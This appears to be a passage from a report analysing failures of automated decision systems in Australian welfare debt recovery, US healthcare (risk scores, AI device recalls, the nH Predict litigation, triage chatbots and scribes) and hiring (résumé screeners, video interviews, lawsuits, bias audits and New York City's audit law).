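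Analysts can limit this bias by working forwards through the timeline, using only the documents each person had on each date. They can also ask how many other papers that person was handling and whether the warning stood out from them. Finally, they can look for similar warnings in projects that succeeded, because a sign that is just as common in those projects would have been little help in predicting failure.

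The two inquiries into Robodebt disagreed about what Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015, should have noticed. The Royal Commission stressed that Morrison had signed the February document saying that the plan needed new legislation, then did nothing to make sure the departments prepared it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission stressed that the final proposal was one of 51 in the portfolio's budget submission, and that ministers relied on departments to tell them whether a proposal needed legislation. It concluded that Morrison was unlikely to have noticed the inconsistency between the two documents, and found no corrupt conduct. Designers don't need to settle this dispute, because on either account the final approval depended on a busy person spotting an omission, which is a weak safeguard.

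Allowing for hindsight doesn't excuse everyone. By early 2017 ministers and officials had the press reports and the letter about averaging, so we can criticize the decision to continue using only what they knew at the time.

Analysts also have to be careful when they infer motives. The judge who approved the settlement of a class action over Robodebt in 2021 saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and recalled the saying that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy. That is a sensible starting point, but it was only partly right about Robodebt. Five years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had intentionally misled others, one before Cabinet gave its approval and the other during the Ombudsman's investigation. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

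### The pull towards one root cause

An investigation that names only one cause can miss others. Robodebt's failure could reasonably be blamed on the averaging rule, the missing legal advice, the pressure for savings or the removal of human review, and each leads to a different repair. Pittaras and McGregor's annotators assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, not counting organisational ones.

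A good guard against this is to imagine removing one condition at a time and ask what would have happened. Without averaging, most of the false debts would have disappeared, but people would still have received confusing letters about income from years earlier. If averaging had been used but staff had still reviewed files, they might have caught many of the errors. The damage would also have spread far more slowly, since the automated scheme sent out as many letters in a week as staff had reviewed files in a year. An analyst can then shorten the list of causes by dropping any condition whose removal would have changed little.

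The National Anti-Corruption Commission considered independent legal advice the most obvious and effective way to prevent a repeat. It was probably right that competent advice would have stopped this scheme in 2015. But the Commission was examining the conduct of six people, and legal advice would not have fixed the untested screens or the lost letters.

A narrow diagnosis can also leave similar faults in place. In February 2023, more than three years after Robodebt's averaging ended, the same two parts of government told the Ombudsman about a problem with another calculation, called income apportionment. When it was unclear when someone had earned their income, staff had spread it across the days of two or more benefit fortnights. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* explains that they did this in situations where the law did not permit it. Anderson points out in *Commonwealth Ombudsman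 public statement regarding OMI Income Apportionment Lawfulness* that this differs from Robodebt's averaging. The practice had continued until the law changed in December 2020, and the agency paused about 13,000 debt reviews while it sought legal advice. Recording Robodebt's cause as "nobody checked the calculation against the law" would have prompted a review of every formula in the benefits system, but recording it as "averaging annual tax data" would have given an analyst no reason to look for the apportionment problem.

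Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural sources of harm from automated welfare decisions. A team building a benefits system can't remove those sources, but it can record them as conditions its safeguards must withstand.

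## What the healthcare record shows

Robodebt's averaging rule gave wrong answers, and checking a few payslips would have exposed the errors. Failures in clinical AI can be harder to see because the software may be doing exactly what its developers intended. A model can accurately predict a badly chosen target, and an insurer can use a reasonable estimate in a harmful way. Hospitals also buy many products that nobody has shown to improve patients' health, so a fault may emerge only after the sale.

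### A risk score that predicted cost

American health systems run care-management programmes, which give extra nursing support and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many systems use software to rank patients by risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial score of this kind. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, where a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme.

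The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the following year. Cost served as a proxy for illness because insurance records already contain it and sick people generally cost more. But cost also depends on how much care a person can get. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. The model learned this difference correctly and gave Black patients lower scores. Its developers had left race out of the inputs, but that didn't help because the problem was the use of cost as the target.

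Two hypothetical patients have the same five chronic conditions. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other can't easily get time off work for appointments and costs $7,000. A perfect predictor of cost would rank the first patient higher, so a better model or more data would not remove the bias.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing patients' scores with how ill they were. At the programme's threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. An audit that compared predicted and actual costs would have found little wrong, because the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups.

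Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold. The researchers then ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The share rose to 46.5%. This figure is easy to mistake for the result of repairing the model, but the researchers tested that separately, by training new models on different targets:

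| Target of the model | Black share of the top 3% of scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency care | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients and required no new data about them. The number of conditions is still a proxy, though, because a patient needs to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Someone with very poor access to care could look healthy on this measure too.

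The developer's response was unusually constructive. It repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients, found the same bias, and worked with the researchers on a prediction target that combined cost with health. In an experiment with that target, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. This shows that the algorithm could be repaired, but not which customers received a repaired version.

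A hospital considering a risk score should ask exactly what the model predicts, then compare the scores with a separate measure of need in each group of patients. For a care-management score, that measure might include blood pressure or blood sugar results as well as diagnoses.

### What recalls reveal about untested devices

Outside researchers found the bias in the cost score because they had unusually good data. Recalls provide a more routine record of faults in medical devices that the FDA regulates. In a recall, a company removes or corrects a product that breaks the agency's rules. A recall may involve only a software update, and it doesn't necessarily mean anyone was hurt.

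Two studies examined whether AI devices without clinical testing are more likely to be recalled. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall database in November 2024. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed devices authorised up to August 2024. The two samples overlap heavily, so the second study is a different analysis of mostly the same data.

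| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43.4% of recall events came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |
| Link with missing clinical evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one |

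The 43.4% figure is about double the rate that earlier research found for all devices cleared in the same way. But it is based on recall events, and the 60 recalled devices had 182 of them. Counting devices instead, Lee and colleagues estimated that 96.6% had no recall in their first year. Many of the devices were also new in 2024, so any recall of them had to come early. Recalls probably do cluster early, but these features of the data exaggerate the pattern.

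The link with missing validation is also weaker than it first appears. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware. In the later study, the recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. Hardware can overheat or break, and a recall for either reason is weak evidence about the AI.

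Ren and colleagues did account for hardware and for the types of problem that users and manufacturers had reported. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The estimated risk was therefore about a third higher without a study, compared with three times as high in the raw figures. The plausible ranges were wide, roughly 1% to 13% with a study and 2% to 17% without, and the data are compatible with no difference.

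Company type is another possible confounder. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices in the 2025 study but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. But recall counts have the same weakness as incident counts, and large companies may sell more units and find more of their faults.

Neither study can therefore show that clinical testing prevents recalls. A hospital still has good reason to run its own trial of a device that hasn't been validated, because otherwise it has little evidence about how the device performs on patients.

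The causes given for recalls are of limited help to designers. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 recalls. Manufacturers attributed 42% of them to software design and only two to use error, while another 23% were still under investigation. Yet Ren and colleagues, who looked at reported problems, found that 39% of the devices with problems in use (12 of 31) had been recalled, compared with 3.6% of the rest.

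Both findings can be true. The first study counts the official cause of a recall, while the second counts any problem reported about the device, whether or not it led to the recall. People may also describe the same fault differently. If a confusing screen leads a radiologist to read the wrong result, the hospital might report a problem in use, and the manufacturer might later call it a software design fault. A buyer who finds a relevant recall should read the full notice and ask what the user saw and did.

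### How evidence gaps pass from one device to the next

Most AI devices reach American hospitals through the FDA's 510(k) pathway. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 97.1% of 903 AI devices had taken this route. The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The pathway requires some testing, but not necessarily a clinical study. A device without a predicate normally goes through a more demanding process.

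A hypothetical chain of products shows how this can go wrong. Device A detects bleeding on brain scans, and its developer tested it on stored scans from one hospital. Device B has the same purpose and similar technology, so its manufacturer uses A as the predicate. The manufacturer of device C then uses B. Each comparison may be sound, but if nobody tested A on older scanners or on children, the comparisons don't fill that gap. A hospital buying C might reasonably assume that three rounds of review had produced strong evidence.

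Windecker and colleagues note that the FDA's rules allow a voluntarily recalled device to serve as a predicate. This may be harmless if the recall was for a loose cable, but a buyer should check whether the new product inherited the fault.

The public summaries often don't contain enough information to judge the devices. Of the 903 devices, 505 had a reported clinical study, 218 had none, and it was unclear for the other 180. Only 12 of the 505 studies were described as randomised, and more than half had no stated design. Just 29% of the studies gave results by sex, and 23% by age.

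*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by 5 December 2025 to registered trials. For three of these, the main measure was an outcome that directly mattered to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute for such outcomes.

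Three is probably an undercount. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries and searched the medical literature for device names, so they could have missed trials that started after clearance or used another name for the device. They also point out that the FDA does some monitoring that the public can't see. Not every device needs a trial with deaths as the outcome. If software only measures the width of an artery, good evidence that it measures accurately may be enough.

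The case for a patient-outcome trial is stronger when the output changes treatment. A tool may find more tumours without helping anyone if the extra tumours would never have caused symptoms. A tool may also do worse in ordinary use than in its developer's tests, as did the Epic sepsis model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Clearance allows a company to sell a device for a stated purpose, but the buyer still has to find out who tested the version being sold, on which patients, and whether anyone's care improved.

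### nH Predict and the denial of nursing care

The dispute over nH Predict mostly concerns what an insurer did with the tool's output, so more testing before the sale might not have prevented it. The tool estimates how long an older patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which manages this care for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to America's public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group acquired naviHealth in 2020.

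In November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care. It says the tool compares each patient with a database of six million others, and that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the tool's projections. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT had reported that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected length.

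A goal like that could turn a reasonable estimate into a harmful rule. If the tool projects a stay of 17 days, one percent is about four hours, but recovery after a stroke or a broken hip can easily vary by a week or more. Even a model that predicts the typical stay very well would be wrong about many individuals. The effect would depend on whether managers applied the goal to each patient or to the average, since an average would leave room for some long stays.

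UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool as a planning aid that helps staff arrange home care and safety equipment before a patient leaves. UnitedHealth says care coordinators, typically nurses or therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual "without relying on nH Predict".

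According to the same document, coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies. A shorter projection could lead to an earlier review, which would give a physician an earlier chance to end coverage. The tool could then influence denials even if every physician ignored its output. Internal records could show whether this happened and how often.

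The complaint's most quoted claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. It bases this on an allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed when patients challenge them, which doesn't measure how often the model's projections are wrong. The figure also covers only people who appealed. The complaint puts them at roughly 0.2% of policyholders with denied claims, but its source for that estimate is about a different type of insurance.

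If both figures are accurate, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have checked the other 99,800, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 100%. We can't assume the 90% reversal rate applies to the unchecked denials, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while very ill patients with equally strong cases may not manage to.

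Official investigators have found better grounds for concern, although their evidence doesn't isolate the tool's effect. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined how Medicare Advantage insurers handled care after hospital stays. It found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of advance requests for such care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*. The company said the report mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored government criteria requiring greater scrutiny of this care.

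The rise came while the company was automating several parts of the process, so nH Predict can't be assumed to have caused it. UnitedHealth also says its physicians never relied on the tool to deny advance requests. High reversal rates aren't unique to one company. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 19 such organisations and raises concerns about their initial refusals of nursing-facility admission. Those decisions may have been poor whether or not AI was involved.

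In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, explicitly leaves open whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's goals and use, on its internal AI review board, and on how it evaluated and paid relevant staff. The company can withhold the source code and underlying data. The case may therefore reveal a good deal about how staff used the tool but much less about its accuracy.

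The plaintiffs have not yet had a trial. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected policyholders, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed, because on 1 September the court told both sides to propose changes to the timetable (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). A similar case against the insurer Humana is also at an early stage. Humana has until 13 January 2027 to respond to the plaintiffs' request for class status (US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, *Order*, 2026).

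Without waiting for the verdict, an insurer building a similar tool can log each projection with the review date, the final decision and the reviewer's reasons, then check whether shorter projections lead to more denials among similar patients. It should also avoid rewarding staff for matching the projection, because patients would then gain little from having a person make every decision.

### Chatbots and AI scribes

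A chatbot's advice, unlike a risk score, depends on how the patient describes the problem. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advice helps. The study gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what condition the person described might have and what that person should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

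When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

Much of the models' knowledge was lost in conversation with users. People left out important symptoms and often failed to pick out a model's correct suggestion. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

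The participants were acting out scenarios, and the models dated from 2024, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to current products. Newer models may ask better questions. But the researchers also found that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how real people would fare, so a developer who wants to show that a newer chatbot has solved the problem needs to test it with people.

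AI scribes can fail in a different way, by adding a false sentence to the patient's record that influences care long after the appointment. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) examined OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper, which some medical transcription products have used. In about 1% of the audio segments, the transcript contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. This was more common for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. The recordings were not medical appointments, and OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings. An appointment contains many segments, though, so if a scribe had the same error rate, well over 1% of its notes could be affected.

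*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of two commercial scribes with 238 physicians. One product reduced the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while the other made no clear difference. Doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies happened "occasionally", and there was one mild safety event. These findings are fairly reassuring, but they depend on doctors noticing errors, and ECRI's survey gives some reason to doubt that they do. A stronger test would have independent reviewers compare a sample of notes with the recordings and count omissions as well as invented details.

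Some of these failures resemble earlier ones. An exam score is a proxy for helping patients, much as cost was a proxy for illness, and a model can score well without being useful. Relying on a busy doctor to catch a scribe's mistakes also resembles the older practice of treating human review as a complete safeguard. A newer problem is that generated text has no fixed set of possible errors. A designer can count a risk score's false positives, but has to decide in advance which omissions, inventions and changes of advice would be dangerous in a generated answer. Errors are also hard to notice when the text is fluent.

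| Failure pattern | Case | What a new clinical system should have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy target | Care-management score | Scores match a separate measure of need in each patient group |
| Thin evidence at approval | Devices cleared by equivalence | Results for this version on patients like the buyer's, with outcomes if it changes treatment |
| Estimate used as a limit (alleged) | nH Predict | Logs showing that staff depart from projections when patients need it, without penalty |
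| Knowledge lost in conversation | Triage chatbots | People using it choose the right care more often than people without it |
| Invented or missing text | AI scribes | Error counts from independent comparison of notes with recordings |

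## What the hiring record shows

An employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job, whereas a hospital usually finds out eventually whether a patient was ill. A hiring tool can therefore turn away good candidates for years without anyone noticing. Because these outcomes are missing, developers are also tempted to use a proxy target that is easier to record, such as whom the company hired in the past.

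### Amazon's résumé screener

The evidence for the best-known failure of this kind comes from a single Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). It describes software that Amazon engineers began building in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The engineers built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them on résumés, mostly from men, that the company had received over ten years.

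By 2015 the company had noticed that the models treated men and women differently for technical jobs. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and résumés from graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers made the models neutral towards those terms, but could not be sure that other terms weren't having the same effect. The models gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés.

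The public evidence for all this is thin. Dastin relied on five people who spoke anonymously. Amazon has not published the models, the data or any error rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the penalty was. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone. Dastin also reported that the models often recommended unqualified people, with results close to random, which most retellings leave out. Even if Amazon had fixed the gender bias, the tool might not have worked.

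Deleting gender from the data would not have been enough, because the wording of a résumé can indicate it. Suppose 80% of past applicants were men, so the odds that a given résumé came from a man are 4 to 1. If men are three times as likely as women to use a certain verb, the odds for a résumé containing it are 12 to 1, or a 92% chance that it came from a man. A second, unrelated clue of the same strength raises the odds to 36 to 1, or 97%. If recruiters used to prefer men, any such clue helps a model predict whom they chose, and a model with 50,000 terms to draw on has many such clues.

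*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) trained models to identify people's occupations from nearly 400,000 online biographies. The models still identified men's and women's occupations correctly at different rates after the researchers removed names and pronouns. Developers therefore need to record gender separately from the model's inputs so they can check whether its scores differ between men and women.

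### Video interviews and the question of validity

HireVue sells software that scores recorded job interviews. In the Washington Post story *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job*, Harwell (2019) reported that facial movements could make up 29% of an applicant's score. That November the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the practice was unfair and deceptive.

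HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. It said its language analysis had improved so much that facial analysis no longer added significant value, and it continued to score what applicants said. A feature can carry weight in a score while only duplicating information from another feature, so facial analysis could have affected applicants' scores without adding new information. Applicants had been judged partly on their faces for years before HireVue's own research found that it didn't need facial analysis.

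A hiring score is valid if it measures what the employer wants it to. The usual test is to score people when they apply, then compare the scores with how well they later do the job. Even good methods predict performance only modestly. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimated the average correlation between structured interviews and job performance at 0.42, the highest of the methods they compared. That correlation accounts for about 18% of the variation in performance. A vendor who claims near-perfect prediction is probably measuring something else, such as agreement with recruiters.

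Reporters have found cruder problems. For *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* (2021), a story by Wall and Schellmann in MIT Technology Review, Schellmann answered an English-language interview by reading aloud a German Wikipedia entry. MyInterview's software transcribed the German as English gibberish and rated Schellmann a 73% match for the job. The company said its algorithm had drawn on the speaker's intonation. One test can't establish an error rate, but a buyer could repeat this one in ten minutes, and a tool that gives nonsense a respectable score should not be used to rank people.

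### One vendor, many employers

A biased recruiter affects one company's applicants, but a screening vendor may serve thousands of companies, so a flaw in its tool can get the same person rejected by many employers. Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each with a 70% chance of screening that person out. If the employers decide independently, the chance of ten rejections is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If all ten use the same tool and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 70%.

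Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday for discrimination in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) notes that one rejection came less than an hour after he applied. Four other applicants over 40 later joined the age claim with similar accounts.

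One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills it extracts from the job posting and the application, then labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday told the court that employers can switch it off or ignore it. Judge Rita Lin replied in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that a tool can take part in a decision without making it. If an employer used the software only to sort applicants by criteria the employer had chosen, Workday would be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet.

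The central claim is disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it to. The plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that the practice caused it. The main rulings so far concern whether they may try:

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Lin dismisses the first complaint but lets Mobley amend it |
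| July 2024 | Disparate impact claims survive, with Workday treated as a possible agent of employers; claims of intentional discrimination fail |
| May 2025 | Applicants over 40 may receive notice of the age claim and join it |
| March 2026 | Federal age law on disparate impact covers applicants as well as employees |
| June 2026 | California law can apply to jobs elsewhere, and a claim that the tools treat employment gaps as a sign of disability can proceed |

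The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* explains the 2024 decision. Lin thought the number and timing of the rejections, along with the alleged use of biased training data, made it plausible that applicants were automatically rejected because of a protected trait. Plausibility is a low bar, and rightly so at that stage. A rejection within the hour could equally come from a rule the employer wrote, such as turning away anyone without a required licence.

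Workday denies the claims. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes its statement that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Amazon's experience shows why that isn't a full answer. The claim about employment gaps raises the same problem, because medical leave can leave a gap in a work history that never mentions illness. Workday also says it tests its products for harm to protected groups, but the public may not see all of those tests. *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (Epstein Becker Green, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge held that legal privilege may protect some bias-testing data Workday prepared at its lawyers' direction, though not the underlying facts about how the tools perform.

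On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class status for the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it.

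Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This weakens the argument that a long run of rejections shows the algorithm is biased. It doesn't clear the tools, because most applications end in rejection anyway and any bias would appear as a difference in rejection rates between similar applicants of different ages. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

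*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, does not depend on proving bias. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collected data about applicants from social media and elsewhere, scored them from zero to five, and let employers filter out low scorers before anyone read their applications. They argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau, which would have to tell people about their reports and let them dispute errors.

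Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* reports Eightfold's statement that it does not "scrape social media and the like". The case is now in federal court, and Eightfold asked for dismissal in April. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports its argument that the reporting law doesn't cover software that analyses applicants' own information for an employer's internal use. In October, Mills (2026) still treated the question as open in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*. If the plaintiffs win, even an accurate and unbiased scoring tool would need a way for applicants to see and correct their data.

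### Name-swap tests of language models

Lawsuits move slowly partly because applicants can't see how the software treated anyone else. An applicant can get around this by submitting the same application twice with one detail changed. One applicant to iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, submitted two applications that differed only in birth date and got an interview only with the later date. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000 in 2023.

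Researchers now run the same test on language models by changing the name on a résumé. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that turn text into lists of numbers, which software can use to rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The study put 120 names on more than 500 real résumés and made over three million comparisons with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations.

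White-associated names came out significantly ahead of Black-associated names in 85% of the tests, and women's names ahead of men's in 11%. Black men's names never came out ahead of White men's. Each test compares whole groups of résumés, so the 85% doesn't mean that a White applicant beats an equally qualified Black applicant 85% of the time. The percentages also don't measure the size of the advantage, which can be small and still statistically significant when there are millions of comparisons.

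Later audits mostly used chat models, which read a résumé and give a score or a decision, and the results look quite different. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) asked 22 models to choose between two candidates at a time, across 70 professions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10%.

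| Audit | Who did better | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | White over Black, and men over women more often than the reverse | Significant in 85% of tests for race |
| An and colleagues | Women over men, but Black men did worse | About 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired |
| Rozado | Women over men | Models chose the woman 57% of the time |
| Karvonen and Marks | Black over White and women over men | Up to 12% in interview rates |

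These studies can all be right about the models they tested. Ranking by similarity is a different task from giving a verdict. Developers also train chat models to avoid offensive answers, which may push some of them toward favoring women. The direction of the bias evidently isn't a fixed property of language models. A buyer who has read only the first study might correct for a bias against women that the product doesn't have, and make the opposite bias worse.

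Karvonen and Marks also found that instructions telling a model not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed when the tests included the realistic details. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias. Removing names didn't solve the problem either, because models could infer race from clues such as the college an applicant attended. Editing the models' internal representations of race and gender worked better, and usually cut the difference to under 1%. An employer that rents a model through a vendor normally can't do this itself, so it would have to ask the vendor to do it.

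In Rozado's study, the models picked whichever candidate came first in the prompt about 63% of the time. An employer using such a tool might see equal results for men and women and still be choosing people partly by the order of their files.

### The four-fifths rule

American employers often check for disparate impact with the four-fifths rule from the 1978 federal guidelines. They divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio. Regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 40% ÷ 60%, or 0.67, and the tool fails. It would have to select at least 48 of the women to pass.

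The rule helps identify hiring processes that need further investigation, but passing it is poor evidence that a process is fair. With ten applicants in each group, one extra selection can move the ratio from 0.6 to 0.8. A process can also fail the rule when every stage passes. If a résumé screen, a video interview and a final ranking each have a ratio of 0.85, the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.61.

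A more basic problem is that the rule ignores whether the tool picks the right people. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and that 40 in each group could do the job well. Two invented tools each select 50 men and 50 women:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Capable men selected | 20 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Capable women selected | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Impact ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both tools have a perfect ratio, but Tool A does no better than random selection. Tool B finds every capable man but chooses women at random, so it rejects half of the capable women, and the women it selects will perform worse on average than the men. A manager might then conclude that women are weaker at the job.

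Raji and colleagues complain that audits of hiring tools focus on the four-fifths rule and rarely mention validation, which takes for granted that the tool works. The omission is odd because disparate impact law generally requires an employer to justify a practice with unequal results by showing that it is related to the job. Employers who skip validation because their ratio looks fine may later need it to defend the tool.

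Federal support for the doctrine is weakening. Mills reports that the Justice Department argued in a June 2026 memorandum that the employment commission's guidelines on disparate impact conflict with the Civil Rights Act. In September, 14 state attorneys general replied that the doctrine remains lawful and that they would enforce it. Private lawsuits such as Mobley's can still continue.

### New York City's audit law

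New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the best test so far of whether mandatory audits work. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and give candidates ten business days' notice. The audit reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The city sets no minimum ratio, and the audit need not cover age or disability, so an employer could comply while using a tool that discriminates in the ways Mobley alleges.

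The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers in some circumstances, which can hide a failure. If one employer selects 80 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women, and another selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the second employer's ratio is 0.6, but the pooled ratio is 0.87.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition.

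*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the Office of the New York State Comptroller, found the city's enforcement ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The city had also relied on complaints, which is a poor method because applicants rarely know that software has scored them. Its telephone service misrouted most of the auditors' test calls. According to Mills, the city began proactive investigations in January 2026 and has since issued its first substantial fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

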